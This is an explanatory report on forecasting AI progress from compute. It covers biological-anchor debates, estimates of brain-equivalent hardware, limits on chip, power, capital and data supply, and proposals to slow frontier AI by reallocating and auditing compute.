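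The later dates are unrealistic because, on current trends, the training run in 2032 would cost over 4,000 times as much as Grok 4's. At $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4 cost at least $280 million, so the 2032 run would cost more than $1 trillion. The calculation still shows how much the forecast depends on growth rates. With the same anchors as in 2020, the long-horizon median arrives two decades before Cotra's median date.

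### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this whole way of estimating compute in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He mainly argues that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so we can't infer how much a computer will need from how much a brain uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but that was no reason to predict that AGI would arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AGI needs depends on how it is built, and nobody knows how to build it yet.

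Yudkowsky also argued that earlier forecasts of this kind, such as Moravec's, had failed. He noted that people who forecast AI tend to place it about thirty years away, whatever the year, as Cotra did in 2020 with her median of 2050. He expected AGI sooner than she did. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky had bet on 2030 at even odds, though not entirely seriously.

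Some readers thought he had treated Moravec unfairly. In 1988 Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power to match the human brain before 2010, and that a $1,000 computer would by 2030. Moravec expected machines equal to people in about forty years, around 2028, so that forecast has not failed yet.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model but still found it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on when AGI will arrive. For instance, if repeating all of evolution would be more than enough, AGI should not need more than about 10^41 FLOP. This answers the electricity example only in part, because the upper limit is so high that it excludes very little, and a better method could always need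 less compute than the lower limit.

Other defenders pointed out that compute has grown by many more factors of ten than the number of researchers, and that experiments with old and new programs show that a large part of past progress came from hardware. They concluded that a forecast based on compute should do better than one that ignores it. They added that anyone who disagrees with Cotra's weights can change them in her model.

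The disagreement is clearest over her unit, the 2020 FLOP. Her model assumes that better algorithms make each FLOP more effective by a factor that is the same for all purposes and grows smoothly. But if the methods of 2020 could never produce AGI with any amount of compute, the required number of 2020 FLOP would be infinite and the unit would be useless. Chess-style search had this problem with Go. Even when an old method keeps improving with more compute, the conversion factor can depend on scale, as it seems to with LSTMs and transformers.

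Events so far have supported each side on a different point. Yudkowsky was right to distrust Cotra's dates and to expect AI sooner. But no new method has replaced the transformer since 2020, and Cotra's dates were late largely because spending and algorithmic efficiency, which her model included, grew faster than she assumed.

### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how AGI might work, thinks AGI will need important new ideas but surprisingly little hardware. He counts a system as AGI only if it can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He argues that once people understand how the brain learns and spend a few years improving their programs, such a system could run at 10^14 FLOP/s. He considers that a cautious upper limit, and a single RTX 4090 graphics card comes close to it.

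He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but takes the low end for the number of synapses and allows 1 FLOP per signal. This gives

10^14 synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 FLOP = 10^14 FLOP/s

He then argues that even this estimate is too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not imitate individual neurons. Imitations of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz, are an example. Programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, but a nearly perfect imitation strained a 3,000-megahertz computer. Byrnes guesses that copying the brain's method instead of its neurons would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 100.

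More surprisingly, he estimates that the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge that a language model also has, and that this amounts to about 10^10 bits. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could hold everything the cortex stores and read through it about 100 times a second.

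Engineers and other readers raised several objections:

- **Sparse connections.** Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply full tables of numbers, and a table of the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros. One critic estimated that a brain model run this way would need 10^17 FLOP/s.
- **Memory speed.** A card that runs a single copy of a model has to fetch the parameters again at every step. The same critic put the requirement at 10^14 bytes a second, about 100 times what an RTX 4090 can read.
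- **Memory size.** An engineer who works on AI chips counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. At one byte per connection, that makes 68 terabytes, or the memory of about 2,800 such cards.
- **Learning.** Synapses change in complicated ways as a person learns. Another critic allowed 1,000 FLOP a second for each synapse, which again gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

Byrnes answers that the first three assume a program with one stored number for each synapse. The brain may use a thousand synapses to store one bit, because it needs that bit in a thousand calculations at once, whereas a computer can store it once and look it up. Language models are evidence for his view, since they use a small fraction of 68 terabytes to store more facts than any person knows. His critics reply that compact storage has a drawback, because a compact model uses most of its parameters at every step, while the brain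 activates only a few of its connections.

Nobody can settle how much compute AGI needs without knowing the method for building it. The objections are strong against plans to simulate a brain. They are weaker against Byrnes, but only because he is describing a program that doesn't exist. His estimate is best taken as a reason to think AGI could run on one graphics card, and the objections as reasons to think it might need hundreds or thousands.

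Byrnes suggests that training might also take little compute. A person can become a competent engineer by age 20, and those 20 years take only 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that is 6×10^22 FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-4, and one H100 could do it in two years. Byrnes is much less confident about the compute needed for training than for running, and the estimate again leaves out whatever evolution contributed.

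### What "compute overhang" means

If Byrnes is right, there is already a large compute overhang, but people use that term in several ways. An early version, in a Foresight Institute article from about 2008, was the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI would arrive when the power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post, recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time. The post and its comments include the following meanings.

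| What people mean by an overhang | The gap they have in mind |
|---|---|
| Enough hardware for AGI already exists | Between the world's chips and what the best possible method would need |
| Training runs could quickly become larger | Between the largest run so far and the largest a developer could soon carry out |
| A new method could reach AGI early | Between what a newly found method needs and what developers already have |
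| The first AGI could improve quickly | Between what the first AGI can do and what better algorithms could do with the same compute |
| Running is cheaper than training | Between the compute that trains a model and the compute that runs one copy |

The post dismisses the meaning in the top row because a perfect method might need very little hardware, so "enough" is uninformative without a specified method. One reader replied that the idea becomes useful when it includes a probability, such as the chance that one or two easy insights would make AGI possible with far less compute than today's largest runs use. That is close to the meaning in the third row, which is the one used here.

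### Sudden or gradual arrival

Byrnes thinks a lack of ideas is holding back AGI. In his view, extra chips will bring little progress towards it until someone has those ideas. By then the necessary chips will already be in place, so a developer could go from a weak demonstration to a very capable system without building more. Other people would notice little until it happened.

On a scaling view, each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by a similar amount, and each increase takes money and construction. Developers use compute as they get it, so there is never a large unused stock for a new method to exploit. AGI would then arrive through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, so people would have some warning.

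Neither pattern is certain even if the view behind it is correct. The first program based on a new idea is usually inefficient, as early neural networks were, so a brain-like method might have little practical use for years. Scaling can also suddenly change what people can use AI for, because a model that does nearly all of a job reliably is much more valuable than one that often fails.

The two views also lead to different advice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner might be safer, because a smaller overhang would make the change slower. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument because there are already enough chips.

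### How many copies could run

Whichever view is correct, a developer that has trained an AGI could immediately run many copies. Moravec made this point in 1998, when he wrote that each animal has to learn for itself, but a robot could receive a copy of a program that a large computer had spent months training.

The number of copies follows from the earlier approximations for a model with N parameters and D training tokens: 6ND FLOP to train it and 2N FLOP for each token it writes. If training lasts T seconds, the same chips could afterwards produce

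6ND / (2N × T) = 3D/T tokens per second

The model's size cancels out when estimating how many copies the training chips could run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. The same chips could then produce about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 145,000 copies each writing 40 tokens a second, which is about ten times as fast as a person reads.

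In practice the number would be lower. Chips are perhaps 3 to 10 times less efficient at generating text than at processing it, which would leave about 15,000 to 50,000 copies. Each copy also needs its own memory for the task it is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a cluster of 24,000 has about 1,900 terabytes. If each copy needed one gigabyte, memory would hardly limit the number of copies. An AGI that kept track of months of work might need a terabyte per copy, and then the cluster could run fewer than 2,000.

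Estimates of brain compute give a similarly wide range. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could perform about 1.7×10^21 FLOP/s. They could run 17 million copies of an AGI at human speed if each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes believes, or 17,000 if each needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range.

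## What would happen if compute grew more slowly or data ran short

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts. Much of that growth came from repurposing existing resources. Factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. The internet already held a vast stock of text. Developers can draw on such reserves only once, so forecasters have tried to estimate when compute or data will run short and how much that would slow AI.

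### What limits the supply of compute

TSMC, which makes 90–95% of the world's most advanced chips, already seemed close to full capacity in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Output is still rising fast. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the gain came from a switch to more powerful ones.

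AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate reposted in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Memory makers increased output partly by converting production lines that had made DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones, and DRAM is now scarce too.

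Data centres also need electricity. OpenAI's had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 new US power plants waited about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines took about ten years.

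The last limit is money. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The cloud companies that lead the construction already put most of their operating profits into this spending, and they are raising it by about 70% a year. Each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, so 70% more spending buys about 2.5 times as much compute. That matches the growth in the computing power of chips sold.

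### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run could feasibly use about 2×10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

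The forecast now looks cautious about chip supply. Epoch calculated that such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one developer could get that many if the world had about 100 million. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including roughly 13 million that year. If annual sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

Power has also grown faster than Epoch assumed. Its central estimate was that all AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 GW in 2030, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone may have 10–12 GW by the end of 2026. The 2030 training run would need about 6 GW, which could be about half of the "low double-digit" gigawatts that OpenAI projects it will have in 2027.

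The size of training runs is harder to judge. Grok 4, still the largest known run at 5×10^26 FLOP, was on course when it came out in July 2025, because growth of about 3x a year from then would have reached 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If it is still the largest known run at the end of 2026, the growth needed rises to about 4.5x a year. Developers have had the chips for larger runs but have put much of their compute into experiments, post-training and serving customers. The 2024 study left open whether they would choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training at the scale projected for 2030.

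Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will start to limit training runs above 2×10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the size forecast for 2030. Processing more data in parallel at each training step might overcome this. All known runs have used less than a fortieth of that threshold, so neither the problem nor the remedy has been tested at that scale.

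### Why growth may slow

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

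To keep compute growing 4x a year, capital spending would then have to rise about 2.7x a year, even if chips kept improving at their recent rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates the time between planning a model and releasing it, depending on how much new hardware the model needs.

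| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. These delays accumulate because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They want to see the returns on each stage before paying for the next. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2x a year, a rate at which it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Accounting for the delays, Epoch moved that date to about 2035.

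Spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing 4x a year while OpenAI's is growing 3x. Investors have evidently been willing to pay for the next stage sooner than Epoch expected. The longer waits for power plants and chip factories remain, and they will matter more as spending grows.

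### How far a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows when either training compute or algorithms improve. Algorithms improve when developers spend more compute on experiments, but new ideas become harder to find as the field advances. In the long run,

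growth of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth of experiment compute

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where growth means the annual change in the natural logarithm. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.885, times as fast as compute. With compute growing 4x a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, which is the trend METR measured from 2019 to 2025. With compute growing 2x a year, it doubles about every 14 months.

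Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if compute gives diminishing returns. In that version of the model, the milestone of one-week tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

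The estimated delay depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Suppose compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, and a milestone would have taken four years at the old rate. If algorithmic progress slows too, the milestone takes eight years. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, it takes about 5.4 years. The assumption therefore accounts for about 2.6 of the four years of delay.

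Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion. As a check, they added human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents could make research labour grow much faster than 1.6x a year. On their figures, which give labour a weight of about two thirds in research, effective labour would have to grow nearly 7x a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x. If labour's weight is only one third, which is closer to its share of companies' spending, effective labour would have to grow about 57x a year. Tadepalli's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of effective labour alongside a doubling of research compute, is far below both.

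The evidence for the model is fairly thin. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope relating compute to the horizon explained about 91% of the variation, but the gains levelled off for the largest models. The model also relies on the horizon having grown at a steady rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days since 2019. If compute growth did not speed up by a similar amount, the horizon and compute are less closely tied than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

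Toby Ord expects progress to slow before OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his series on AI and compute gives his forecast as "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which fits his argument that reinforcement learning has used up its easy gains. It is too early to test the forecast, but the best ECI scores were still rising at their usual rate in November 2026. If progress slows while compute keeps growing at its old rate, weaker returns will be a better explanation than a shortage of chips.

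### When the text runs out

The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion after removing duplicates, though the usable amount could be as low as 100 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters grow in proportion to data, so a training run on the whole web would use about 30 times more of each and about 900 times more compute. With training compute growing 4x a year, developers would reach that point in about five years, around 2029. Images and video might add about 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much they would help with language and reasoning.

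Developers could run short of text earlier because they often train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts "some trouble" with the supply of text at the level of compute available in 2026, and much more by 2028–2030. Another forum forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that text and compute will become scarce at about the same time. Once the text ran out, developers could continue pretraining by adding parameters or reusing text, but the part of the loss due to limited data would shrink slowly, if at all.

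Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data: tasks, a simulated environment in which the model can attempt them, and a way to score the results. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. But money does not remove every constraint. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments, needs experts in attacking AI systems to design some of the tasks, and he can hire only so many. He warns that trying to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

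Work with no quick, reliable test is harder still. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research plan was wise or a company will do well over decades. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research itself depends on such skills, and that much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee at TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough material and longer to learn how to use it. Davidson replies that a learning method as efficient as a person's would need far less data, and that AI researchers could probably find one quickly. His answer depends on finding such a method first, and Reed doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at finding new learning methods.

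### Can compute be turned into data?

If a model can write its own training material, a developer with enough chips need not run out. Epoch's 2024 study estimated the cost. Take a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, and use it to write all the data for a successor with ten times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the successor needs 3.16N parameters and 3.16D tokens, so

training = 6 × 3.16N × 3.16D ≈ 60ND

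The older model normally uses 2N FLOP to write each token. Its ordinary output would be too poor to train a better model, so Epoch assumed that it reasons step by step, at ten times the cost, and that this raises the quality to the level of a model trained with ten times more compute. Then

writing the data = 20N × 3.16D ≈ 63ND

Synthetic data would therefore about double the compute needed. With compute growing 4x a year, that is a delay of only six months.

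The assumption about quality is the weak point in this calculation. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate many answers, keep those that pass a test and train on them. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and it has helped developers fill gaps in their models' abilities. Where no such test exists, another model has to judge the answers. That model may share the first one's mistakes, in which case extra compute helps less and less. Training repeatedly on flawed output can make models worse.

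Distillation also turns compute into data, but it mainly helps a smaller model catch up with a larger one. AlphaGo Zero is a better example of a model surpassing the one that produced its data. DeepMind spent about 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the network, and the rules of Go always determined who won. The claim is well supported for problems with reliable tests, but still unproven for the work that Reed describes. The claim also implies that a shortage of data can become a shortage of compute. Transformer cites guesses that generating data already takes about 20% of AI companies' compute.

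### Slowing AI by moving compute

Research could also lose compute because AI companies choose to slow down, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use a smaller share of their chips for work that makes models more capable. In the paper's examples, this work takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

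Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and what data it used. It would classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen count experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with any of these as capability work. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

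An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. To stop companies from evading this by serving a customer that generates training data with their model and then buying the data, the proposal would also ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests a version in which companies move resources out of automated AI research only once that research crosses a risk threshold.

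Dean and Larsen's plan has to cover experiments as well as large training runs. By Denain and Wu's figures, limiting only final training runs would have left about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute unaffected.

The plan also works only if progress depends on research compute. The table shows the effect of a cut from 66% to 20% under the earlier production function, with equal starting weights on labour and compute. The last row instead assumes that research depends on compute alone.

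| How easily labour replaces compute | Pace of algorithmic progress after the cut | Growth in labour that would undo the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 61% | 2.0x |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 55% | 3.3x |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.71) | 51% | 11x |
| Not at all, and only compute matters | 30% | impossible |

The immediate slowdown is substantial in every row, so the plan does not require compute to be a strict bottleneck. Whether the slowdown lasts depends on how much labour a company can add. AI agents could supply that labour, but Dean and Larsen count the chips that run the agents as part of the 20%, so running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments. More efficient or more capable agents could still add labour without using more chips.

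Barnett found that about half of the methods he studied needed no more than eight H100s. This is less favourable to the plan, because an auditor would struggle to notice work that small. If an error of 6% means 6% of all compute, an auditor could have missed about 100,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI at the end of 2025. The plan works best if most of the difficulty is in testing ideas near the frontier, where experiments are too large to hide.

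Limiting research to a fixed share of compute also delays progress without permanently slowing it, because total compute keeps growing. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces research compute 3.3-fold. A company whose compute grows 4x a year would make up the loss in about 10 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, its AI would end up about 10 months behind the old trend and then advance at the old pace. The company may lose less ground relative to rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American developers' 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, which implies that a 3.3-fold cut is worth less than six. If chip supply slowed so that a company's compute only doubled each year, the same cut would set its research back by about 21 months.
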